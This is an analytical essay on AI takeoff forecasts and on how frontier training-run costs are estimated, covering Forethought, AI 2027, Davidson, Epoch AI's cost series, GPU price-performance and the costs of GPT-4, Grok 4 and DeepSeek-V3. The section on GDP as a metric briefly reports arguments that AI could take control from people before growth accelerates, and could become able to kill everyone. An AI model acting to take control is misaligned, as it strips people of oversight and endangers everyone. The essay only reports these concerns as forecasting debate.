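Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress slows. Because the range includes both outcomes, the paper gives only about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating. Even without that acceleration, fully automated research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

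Forethought estimates, with a good deal of guesswork, that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs before it reaches its limits. Spending could not produce a gain that large, because scaling up a $500 million training run by even six OOMs at constant prices would cost $500 trillion, about five times the world's annual output. Better software could produce the same gain in effective compute with no change in the training budget, in which case spending would not signal the takeoff.

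Forethought identifies two obstacles that could make spending relevant again: the compute needed for experiments and the time it takes to train each new generation of models. If experiments are the bottleneck, developers would have a strong reason to buy more chips, but they would use them for research, so the cost of the final training run might hardly change.

This is what happens in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a takeoff within that year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that the leading company's compute in the scenario grows 3.4× a year, with higher spending contributing a factor of about 2.4 and cheaper computation a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Those rates are ordinary, even a little slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending,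 whereas Dean projected a cost of $40 billion for the leading company.

In 2027 the research speed-up grows much faster than spending. The last two rows of the table are Dean's quarterly totals multiplied by his shares for each use.

| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI research | 4× | 10× | 50× | 2,000× |
| All compute spending | $20 billion | $25 billion | $30 billion | $45 billion |
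| Of which training runs | $6.0 billion | $6.8 billion | $6.6 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Of which experiments | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $8.4 billion | $15.8 billion |

Spending on training rises by half while research becomes 500 times faster. The company starts no new large pre-training run (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) and keeps training its existing model. Spending on experiments rises more than fivefold. If this account is right, forecasters would learn more from how a company divides its compute than from how much it pays for the final run. Dean describes this division as a best guess, and it assumes the scenario's rapid progress, so the table illustrates what a software-driven takeoff could look like but is not evidence that one will happen.

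In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the scenario. With median settings, the new model forecasts that AI will first outperform the best human programmers at the end of 2031, five years later than the old model did. Two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI helps research before then. One comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another from including experimental compute, which the old model omitted. Changes to other settings account for the rest.

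Software still supplies most of the progress towards very capable AI in most of the new model's simulations, but runaway software progress is less common. The model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In 38% of simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and progress relies more on a growing supply of compute. With one of the forecasters' settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance that it follows within three years. The slower simulations leave time for compute spending to affect progress and for outsiders to observe that spending.

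*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by contrast, assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, an assumption that rules out a software-driven explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

### Whether spending lags as GDP does

Many forecasters have used economic output, rather than spending, to measure takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, rejects this and similar uses of GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argues that AI could take control from people before growth accelerates at all. He is concerned with the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, and GDP may not have moved by then.

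In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader suggested looking at individual countries instead. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure, since growth would speed up there first, but he thought most of his points still applied. Davidson, whose own model forecasts GDP, accepts much of Kokotajlo's argument. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he expects slow deployment to shorten the time between AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year and AI that could kill everyone, and he thinks AI that could kill everyone could plausibly come first.

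The part of the argument about GDP lagging doesn't apply to training spending. GDP lags because companies have to adopt AI, reorganise their work and get past regulators before output rises. A developer has to pay for compute before the model exists, so spending comes before capability and well before output. In Davidson's model, the "wake-up", when AI investment starts to grow much faster, comes at 6% automation, and in GATE the investment comes before the revenue. If takeoff needs a great deal of new hardware, spending is a signal of it years earlier than GDP.

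But Kokotajlo's broader point, that an economic total can miss the decisive event, applies fully to a software-driven takeoff. GDP would eventually reflect such a takeoff, but training spending might never do so, because the takeoff would come from developers making better use of the chips they already have.

Spending estimates also lag behind training runs, because outsiders estimate a run's cost after the developer has released the model. Dean expects companies to delay the release of their best models in 2027 because they are so useful for internal research. A ten-month takeoff might be over before outsiders had estimated the cost of the run that started it, though a ten-year takeoff would leave plenty of time for such estimates.

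### Telling the accounts apart

Every account fits the data as long as spending and capability are both growing quickly. A pause in spending would be much more informative. If compute growth slowed and capability kept accelerating, the software-driven account would become much more credible, whereas the compute-driven account would if capability slowed too. A forecaster would need to know how much compute goes to experiments as well as to final training runs, since a company could keep one constant while greatly increasing the other.

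| Account | Training spending | Price-performance | Capability | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Grows about 3× a year, slows when the largest run can't take a bigger share of chips, may rise again with GDP | Doubling time falls from about 3 years to months | Accelerates as AI automates research | Chips and software both speed up |
| GATE | Jumps as part of a rise in all AI investment to 10% or more of world output | Improves faster as research budgets grow | Rises after the investment | Investment multiplies long before revenue does |
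| Software explosion | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Accelerates within months | Capability jumps with no increase in compute |
| *AI 2027* | Rises by half during 2027 | Improves 1.4× to 1.5× a year | Accelerates within months | Compute moves from training to experiments |
| Compute-driven progress | Sets the pace through the compute it buys | Adds to the compute that a budget buys | Grows in proportion to compute growth | Capability slows when compute growth slows |

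## Estimates of what individual training runs cost

To tell these accounts apart, forecasters need reliable training costs over time, which researchers have to reconstruct from public information about the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough attempt in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They used two methods to estimate the cost of final training runs and a third to estimate the full development cost of four models. They also estimated what the hardware cost to buy. For GPT-4, the highest of these estimates is twenty times the lowest.

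### Three ways to price a run

Every method starts from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. If the developer hasn't published both numbers, researchers estimate the run's FLOP and divide by the speed each chip reached in training. The methods differ in how they price a chip-hour.

The amortized method treats the developer as the owner of hardware that loses value as better chips come out. Chip price-performance had been improving by 0.14 OOMs a year, so Cottier and colleagues assumed that the value of old hardware falls at the same rate:

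*value at the start of training = purchase price / 10^(0.14 × age in years)*

Hardware that is a year old is therefore worth about 72% of its purchase price. The training run costs whatever value the hardware loses while the run lasts:

*hardware cost = value at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32*

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the share of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at its initial rate. The exact loss over a full year is 28%, but the approximation is accurate enough for runs of a few months. The purchase price covers the chip and its share of the server and network. Electricity is added separately and averages 9% of the total, compared with 44% for the chips themselves.

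The assumed rate of depreciation has a modest effect on the estimates. If hardware depreciates faster, each month of training uses up a larger share of its value, but the hardware is also worth less when training starts. Raising the rate from 0.14 to 0.18 increased the estimates by 10% on average, and lowering it to 0.10 reduced them by 15%.

Google's own chips, called TPUs, are harder to price because Google has never sold them. For the fourth generation, Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate of about $2,200 from manufacturing costs and a high estimate of about $12,100 from the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. Guesses like this affect the whole series because 19 of their 41 frontier models depend on them.

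The cloud method avoids all of this by using what a customer would pay to rent the chips:

*cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours*

Cottier and colleagues matched each model to the cloud provider its developer most likely used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and used the discounted price for a three-year commitment. They had asked providers for quotes and found that real prices can be substantially lower than listed prices. Even with this discount, the cloud method gave costs about twice as high on average as the amortized method. A rental price includes the provider's profit, which a developer with its own hardware doesn't pay.

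For example, training BLOOM-176B, an open model whose developers published its chip-hours, took 1.16 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The cloud method gives an estimate of $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour, while the amortized method gives about $0.8 million, or $0.69 per chip-hour.

The full-development method adds the cost of experiments and staff. To account for experiments, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They based this range on a handful of projects. Meta's team put the total cost of its OPT-175B model at roughly twice the cost of the largest run. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their compute on smaller models.

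To calculate staff costs, they counted the contributors named in each model's paper, then estimated what share of their time those people spent on the model (20% in the median case) and what they earned. Median pay was $330,000 a year, including company shares. This takes a lot of work per model, so they did it only for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, or 19% to 33% without the shares. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high to be typical, because Google gets its own chips cheaply and the paper lists 941 contributors.

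### What GPT-4 cost

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy and that the final training run cost $40 million. One can use their formulas to calculate the second figure from the first by assuming that OpenAI used A100s and trained for three months.

An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server and the network bring the cost to $30,600 per chip, so $800 million buys about 26,000 A100s. Cottier and colleagues allow three months for delivery after the chip's release in May 2020. OpenAI finished the three-month training run in August 2022, so the hardware would have been about 21 months old at the start and worth 57% of its original price, or $455 million. The run uses up 8% of that value, or $37 million. Electricity adds a few million dollars.

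| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud prices, if they were twice as high, as on average | about $80 million |
| Final run and experiments, amortized hardware | $90 million |
| The same plus energy and staff | roughly $140–190 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The staff row is derived from the $90 million and hardware's share of development cost, which ranged from 47% to 64% across the four models.

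Which of these figures to use as the cost of GPT-4 depends on the question. The amortized figure of $40 million is useful for judging whether a model can earn back what its training used up. But nobody could have trained GPT-4 with $40 million and no access to a cluster worth hundreds of millions, so the purchase price is a better guide to who could compete. OpenAI's own bill may also have differed from $40 million. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned little hardware even in 2024 and relied on cloud companies, in which case the amortized figure is closer to what the run cost the machines' owner.

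Confusing the purchase price of hardware with the cost of a single training run can distort a forecast. A twentyfold gap equals 3.4 years of growth at 2.4× a year. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) published an Epoch AI projection that the hardware for the most expensive model would cost $140 billion to buy by 2030. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". The $233 billion ceiling that Cottier used in 2023 applies to the cost of a single run, so comparing it with the $140 billion would wrongly suggest that training runs will have nearly reached the limit. With GPT-4's ratio of 20 to 1 between hardware price and run cost, the run itself would cost about $7 billion.

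### How far off the estimates could be

Cottier and colleagues estimate with 90% confidence that the true amortized cost of a model trained on Nvidia-type chips is between 0.3 and 4 times their figure. For GPT-4, that means $12 million to $160 million. The range for models trained on Google's chips is wider, at 0.2 to 5 times. Estimates of hardware purchase prices are more certain (0.5 to 2 times, excluding Google's chips) because they don't depend on how long the run lasted or how old the hardware was.

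Only two models had known costs to check the estimates against. BLOOM's whole project cost about $3 million, and its final run used 37% of the energy, which suggests that run cost about $1.2 million. This is between the cloud and amortized estimates, and closer to the amortized one. For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate was 25% too low and the amortized estimate was 65% too low.

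The methods get within a factor of three for both models, which is somewhat reassuring. But both models cost about a twentieth or less of what GPT-4 did, and their developers published the training details. These two cases don't show how well the methods work on a secretive company's largest run, where the chip-hours also have to be guessed.

The allowance for experiments has held up less well. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses company disclosures and Epoch AI's compute estimates to calculate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. Total R&D compute spending was therefore about 10, 8 and 4 times the cost of the final runs. Even the lowest of these multiples is just above the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues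 used.

Denain and Wu divide up everything a company spends on research compute, including basic research and models it never releases, while the 2024 factor was meant to cover the development of one model. Their OpenAI figure also relies on documents shown to investors before the end of 2024 and on a guess about how the company spreads its research costs over time. Still, the 2024 factor came from projects of 2022 and earlier, so it would be risky to apply it to a frontier company today. Multiplying the cost of a recent final run by 2.2 probably gives an estimate of the model's total cost that is far too low.

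### How fast costs have grown

Errors in the estimated level of costs affect the estimated growth rate less. If every estimate is half the true cost, the growth rate is unchanged. In his 2023 study for Epoch AI, Cottier found that pricing training runs by the actual chips used, instead of a general price trend, roughly doubled the estimated costs. This method also gave a lower growth rate, but only because fewer systems had the necessary data.

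In their 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues started with 276 notable models with compute estimates, published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They kept the 41 that counted as frontier models and fitted a trend line to the logarithm of their costs.

| What was priced | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| The same, without Google's chips | 22 | about 3× | 2.4–3.7× |
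| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Purchase of the hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

Older figures from the same study still circulate. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarized a first version, which covered 45 models and estimated growth of 2.4×, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. That interval is wider mainly because of its 95% level.

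The four matching rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because the methods use mostly the same models and many of the same hardware estimates. The row without Google's chips has a significantly higher growth rate, and its trend line fits the data better. Either Google's costs grew more slowly or the error in the guessed TPU prices changed over time, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Changing the number of models made much less difference, with the top 3, 5 or 20 at any time giving growth rates similar to the top 10.

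### Why the 2023 study found slower growth for large systems

Growth of 2.4× a year is 0.38 OOMs a year, which is between Cottier's 2023 estimates of 0.49 for all systems (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56) and 0.2 for large-scale systems (0.1 to 0.4). It is just inside both intervals, so the estimates are consistent, but the 0.2 figure was a poor guide to later growth.

Cottier attributed much of the gap to the AlphaGo outliers. They had a large effect because his large-scale sample included only systems whose compute was far above the average for their time. In 2017, this criterion favoured extreme cases over models that were merely among the year's largest.

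Later estimates from Epoch AI show how strong this effect can be. They put AlphaGo Zero at $600,000 in October 2017 and PaLM, a Google language model, at $3 million in April 2022. Between those two, cost grew by 0.16 OOMs a year. Starting instead from JFT, a Google image model of July 2017 that cost $20,000, gives 0.46. (The AlphaGo figure is shaky in its own right. Carey's 2018 estimate, which included experiments, was about $10 million.)

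Cottier and colleagues met the same problem in 2024 when they tried other ways of choosing frontier models. Selecting models by their distance from the compute trend left out many early models and made costs appear to grow more slowly. Selecting the top ten models by compute avoids this, because a single extreme system takes up only one place.

The low figure was only partly an artefact, though. When Cottier's data ended in July 2022, the record for the most expensive run had barely moved for over two years.

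### The costliest runs so far

This table lists the models that set a new record for training cost in Epoch AI's estimates, with costs in 2023 dollars. The last column shows how fast the record has grown from each model to Grok 4.

| Model | Released | Cost of final run | Growth per year to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google, translation) | September 2016 | $200,000 | 2.4× |
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, Go) | October 2017 | $600,000 | 2.4× |
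| OpenAI Five (OpenAI, video game) | December 2019 | $4 million | 2.4× |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | November 2022 | $5 million | 5.8× |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $40 million | 3.0× |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | $50 million | 11× |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $500 million | |

The record cost of a training run rises in jumps. It rose by a quarter in the three years before GPT-3.5, then eightfold in four months. It rose by another quarter in the 16 months after GPT-4, then tenfold within a year. Growth settles at 2.4× a year when measured over about six years, but varies widely over one to three years. A forecaster who uses a change in spending as a signal has to account for this, since an eightfold jump and a two-year pause have both been normal.

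The Epoch AI dashboard shows costs growing 3.5× a year, well above the 2.4× here. The choice of models probably explains most of the difference. The 2.4× comes from a sample that includes image models and game-playing systems from 2016 onwards, while the dashboard's compute trend covers language models since 2020, and its cost trend probably does too. But the estimates for GPT-3 and Grok 4, both language models from that period, imply growth of only 2.9× a year, so 3.5× looks a little high. If costs grew 2.4× a year from Grok 4, a run would cost 1% of US GDP in mid-2032, two years later than at 3.5×.

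The whole recent trend depends on the estimate of Grok 4's cost. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $490 million at a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. Adding depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also gives $490 million. Both calculations use the same 246 million hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number. Epoch AI derived it from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. The assumption is based on public statements that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

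A cross-check suggests the cost could have been higher. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision. xAI would have had to run its chips at 57% of that speed to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, though for a version of the chip with slower connections. At 35%, the same run would take about 400 million hours and cost about $800 million at $2 an hour. Faster, lower-precision arithmetic or an error in either estimate could explain the gap.

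GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is missing from the table but probably belongs near the top. Epoch AI's published inputs for a cost estimate are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about $390 million. If the three inputs are independent, an 80% interval runs from roughly $200 million to $750 million, so it isn't certain that Grok 4 cost more.

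At least one leading model of that period cost less. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and that future models would be much bigger, in a message that Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced on his blog.

Very little information is available for 2026. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database and shows a record in July 2026 of roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, about the level Grok 4 had set a year earlier.

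One explanation is secrecy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. Where nothing else is available, Epoch AI can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. A cost estimate based on that inference is better than none, but using it as evidence that spending predicts capability would be circular. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, records labelled "confident" are accurate to within a factor of 3, those labelled "likely" to within a factor of 10, and those labelled "speculative" to within a factor of 30.

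The pause may also be partly real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting much of their compute into experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 was a discouraging example, since testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5.

### Has a run cost a billion dollars?

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's training cost of $40 million and assumed growth of 2.4× a year, which reaches $1 billion in November 2026, so the forecast is now due to be checked.

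In mid-2025, the forecast of a $1 billion training run appeared to be on track. Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million to train, when the trend line was at about $300 million. Doubling that record to $1 billion would have taken until April 2026 at a growth rate of 2.4× a year, or until January 2026 at 3.5×. No published estimate has confirmed a run of that size.

Executives have named much higher figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. The reconstructed costs don't support this. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released from its 2024 work cost about $500 million in total. In 2026 Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, an item on the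 Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If Grok 4's cost is extrapolated at 3.5× a year, it reaches $3.2 billion at the start of 2027, which is within Patel's range. But Patel gave no method, and his figure may well include experiments and staff.

A billion-dollar training run has probably happened by now. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and about a tenth of that would have paid for such a run. But this only shows that a company could afford one. The forecast was about a publicly announced model whose cost outsiders could estimate, so it remains unconfirmed and may stay that way if developers don't disclose the details.

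## Comparing training costs across years

Cottier and colleagues forecast a billion-dollar training run, measured in 2023 dollars. Three years of inflation would raise that threshold to nearly $1.1 billion, so a run that cost $1 billion in late 2026 would fall slightly short. But it would perform far more operations than $1 billion could have bought in 2023. To compare costs from different years, forecasters can correct for consumer prices, hardware prices or the size of the economy, depending on what they want to know.

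### Three corrections applied to one pair of models

A consumer price index tracks the prices of what households buy, such as rent, food and fuel. Dividing a training cost by this index shows how much else the developer could have bought with the money, so the index suits questions about willingness to pay. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) uses the US index to convert every cost to 2023 dollars.

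Timeline models need to convert dollars into computation, which a hardware price-performance index does. Expressing a run's cost as a share of GDP shows how far spending is from a ceiling such as Cotra's 1%.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million to train and that Grok 4, five years later, cost $500 million. Both estimates are in 2023 dollars. The first row of the table converts them back into 2020 and 2025 dollars, respectively.

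| Measure | GPT-3 (2020) | Grok 4 (2025) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars of the year | $1.7 million | $530 million | 310× |
| Constant 2023 dollars | $2 million | $500 million | 250× |
| Share of US GDP | 0.000008% | 0.0017% | 220× |
| Compute bought (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600× |

US consumer prices rose by about 24% between 2020 and 2025, and US GDP rose by about 44%, from $21.4 trillion to about $30.8 trillion. Both changes are small compared with a 250-fold rise in spending. Changes in hardware prices matter more, since Grok 4 would have cost $3.2 billion at GPT-3's cost per operation.

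GDP growth barely affects when spending reaches the ceiling if spending is growing fast. Cottier's ceiling of $233 billion was 1% of US GDP in 2021, and 1% of GDP in 2025 was about $308 billion. Spending that grows 3.5× a year covers the difference in under three months.

Forecasters can easily count inflation twice. Epoch AI's growth rate for the compute per dollar of AI chips is 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars, or 45% in ordinary dollars. A forecaster who combines spending in ordinary dollars with the 49% rate will overstate compute by about 15% after five years.

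### How fast hardware gets cheaper

If Grok 4's training FLOP were unknown, an estimate based on its cost would depend on the hardware index used. With a 250-fold rise in spending, compute would grow about 1,000-fold if hardware price-performance improved by 0.12 OOMs a year, and about 1,900-fold if it improved by 49% a year. Epoch AI has published both rates, along with several others.

| What Epoch AI measured | Period | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Compute from a flat budget after five years |
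|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 graphics chips (GPUs) | 2006–2021 | 0.12 | 2.5 years | 4× |
| Machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 0.14 | 2.1 years | 5× |
| All AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 7× |
| The same, before mid-2024 | 2023–2024 | 0.03 | 12 years | 1.3× |
| The same, after mid-2024 | 2024–2025 | about 0.3 | about 1 year | about 32× |

The top two rows may not differ. In its study of the 470 GPUs, Epoch AI found a rate of 0.146 OOMs a year for 26 that were common in machine learning, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.20. It suspected that laboratories had been buying better chips over time, and it considered a doubling time of 2.5 years (about 0.12 OOMs a year) more reliable. The GPUs with the best price-performance in each month improved more slowly, at 0.10. The 0.14 comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which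 had prices for only 33 chips.

Two other studies give similar rates. The rate in the title of Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) equals 0.11 OOMs per year. Epoch AI's comparison of leading data-centre chips includes each GPU's share of an eight-GPU server in the price and corrects for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that release prices doubled about every five years, while computing speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. These figures imply that speed per dollar doubled roughly every 2 years in 16-bit and every 2.5 years in 32-bit.

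The 49% series instead weights each chip by what buyers spent on it, so it depends on their choices as well as on what manufacturers offer. Until mid-2024, most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI estimates cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell chips then went from nothing in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% of spending at the end of 2025, and the best of them offered 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Three years of data with one big change of generation can't establish a long-run rate. I would be especially wary of extrapolating the doubling since mid-2024, because buyers can only switch to Blackwell once.

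Developers also buy chips some time before they finish training a model on them. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, the average dollar spent on AI chips in the second quarter of 2025 bought about twice the performance of a dollar spent on H100s. Grok 4 came out just after that quarter, but xAI had trained it on H100s. Estimating its training compute from its cost and the prices of the chips then on sale would give about twice the true figure.

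### Fewer bits per number

Part of the progress in chips comes from less precise arithmetic. A 32-bit number is precise to about seven decimal digits. Models can work with less precision, and a chip can do more operations at once when each number has fewer bits. Epoch AI found that machine-learning chips are on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit and 18 times as fast with 4-bit. These figures include the effect of tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply matrices. Epoch AI attributes about half of the overall improvement in chip performance since then to lower precision and tensor cores. It also gives a gain of 59× for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, but the speeds in its own data imply 30×, which agrees with the 2023 study.

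The rates of 0.12 and 0.14 leave all of this out because they compare chips in 32-bit arithmetic, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). The omission has become serious. On Epoch AI's list, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 is only 19% faster than the H200 of 2024 in 32-bit arithmetic, but 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit. It is over 90% slower in 8-bit integer arithmetic, so an index based on that format would fall sharply.

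The 49% series avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. But in measures of training compute, every FLOP counts equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits may therefore get twice as many FLOP per dollar from the same chip while the series stays flat.

These gains from lower precision are limited, which is the main point for forecasting. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Developers also can't always use the fastest format, because low precision can make the trained model less accurate.

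### List prices, margins and shortages

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its data-centre chips, so researchers collect them from news reports and experts. The largest buyers negotiate, and in his 2023 study for Epoch AI, Cottier guessed that they paid half the reported price. He suspected that Nvidia quoted high prices partly as a starting point for bargaining.

Shortages push prices up. The first A100s sold for about $10,000, and demand soon raised the price to $15,000. A developer who bought the same chips a few months later would have spent 50% more, so a cost series would show growth even though compute hadn't changed. Older chips also lose value more slowly than new ones improve. Cottier found that the prices of six Nvidia chips fell by 7% on average in the two years after release, when matching the improvement in new chips would have meant a 43% fall. The chip shortage around 2020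 distorted the 7% figure, though.

Profit margins distort cost comparisons between companies. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI prices these at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 costs about $5,300 to make. If it sold for that instead of $26,000, its performance per dollar would be 4.9 times as high, so most of Google's advantage seems to come from Nvidia's margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outsiders, which should produce a market price.

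A company that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own could cut its training spending severalfold without cutting compute. Export controls raise the spending needed for the same compute. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, gives about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

Using rental prices to estimate training costs avoids having to value the chips, but the estimate depends on which rental price is used. In August 2022, Google Cloud discounted the hourly price of a TPU v4 by 37% for customers who committed for one year and by 55% for three years, so the price without a commitment was more than twice the three-year price.

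Recent papers mostly assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses it for the H800, a version of the H100 for China, and *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses it for the H100. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) also uses it, describing it as close to the 2026 median for its GPU. These prices are assumptions, and the chips differ. Still, if rents had fallen at the 0.14 OOMs a year that Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation, $2 in late 2024 would have become about $1.05 by late 2026. Older chips seem to have lost value more slowly than that.

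### Three prices for GPT-3

GPT-3 shows how much these choices matter for a single run. Cottier's 2023 study for Epoch AI gives two estimates of the model's training cost and compares them with one from Lambda, a cloud company.

| Method | Price of a chip-hour | Share of peak speed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| General price-performance trend | taken from the trend | 35% | $0.7 million |
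| Purchase price of the actual chips, spread over two years | $0.52 | 35% | $1.1 million |
| On-demand cloud rental | $1.50 | 25% | $4.6 million |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip. The general trend includes consumer graphics cards, which offer more operations per dollar, so the top estimate is too low. Nvidia charges extra for data-centre chips, and some of that extra money buys faster communication between chips, which FLOP per dollar doesn't measure.

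The difference between $1.1 million and $4.6 million comes from two assumptions. Lambda's hourly price was 2.9 times Cottier's. Lambda also assumed that the chips ran at 25% of their peak speed instead of 35%, so the same run needed 1.4 times as many hours. Together, these assumptions raise the estimate by a factor of four. Cottier's figures exclude electricity, which would add about $170,000, while a rental price includes it.

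The $4.6 million is a renter's cost and the $1.1 million is closer to an owner's. A forecaster can use either, but mixing them causes errors. In 2023 dollars, the three estimates are $0.8 million, $1.3 million and $5.4 million, which imply that spending grew by 3.5×, 3.2× or 2.4× a year, respectively, to reach Grok 4's $500 million. This range comes entirely from different cost estimates for one model, yet it happens to span the gap between the growth rate on Epoch AI's dashboard and the one that Cottier and colleagues found. Since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 matches a rental price, 2.4× is the closest to a like-for-like comparison.

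### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Changes in what an estimate covers can matter more than changes in prices. The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million H800-hours, which come to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to pre-training. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000 hours, or $10,000.

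According to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out staff. DeepSeek didn't actually pay this sum to anyone because, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, it hadn't rented the servers. The run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. At the H100's 2023 price, that many chips would have cost roughly $60 million, excluding servers and networking. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, believed that DeepSeek had access to about 20,000 H800s and H100s, which it shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus another $944 million to operate.

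The $5.6 million is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the size of the model and its data that the run took 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour.

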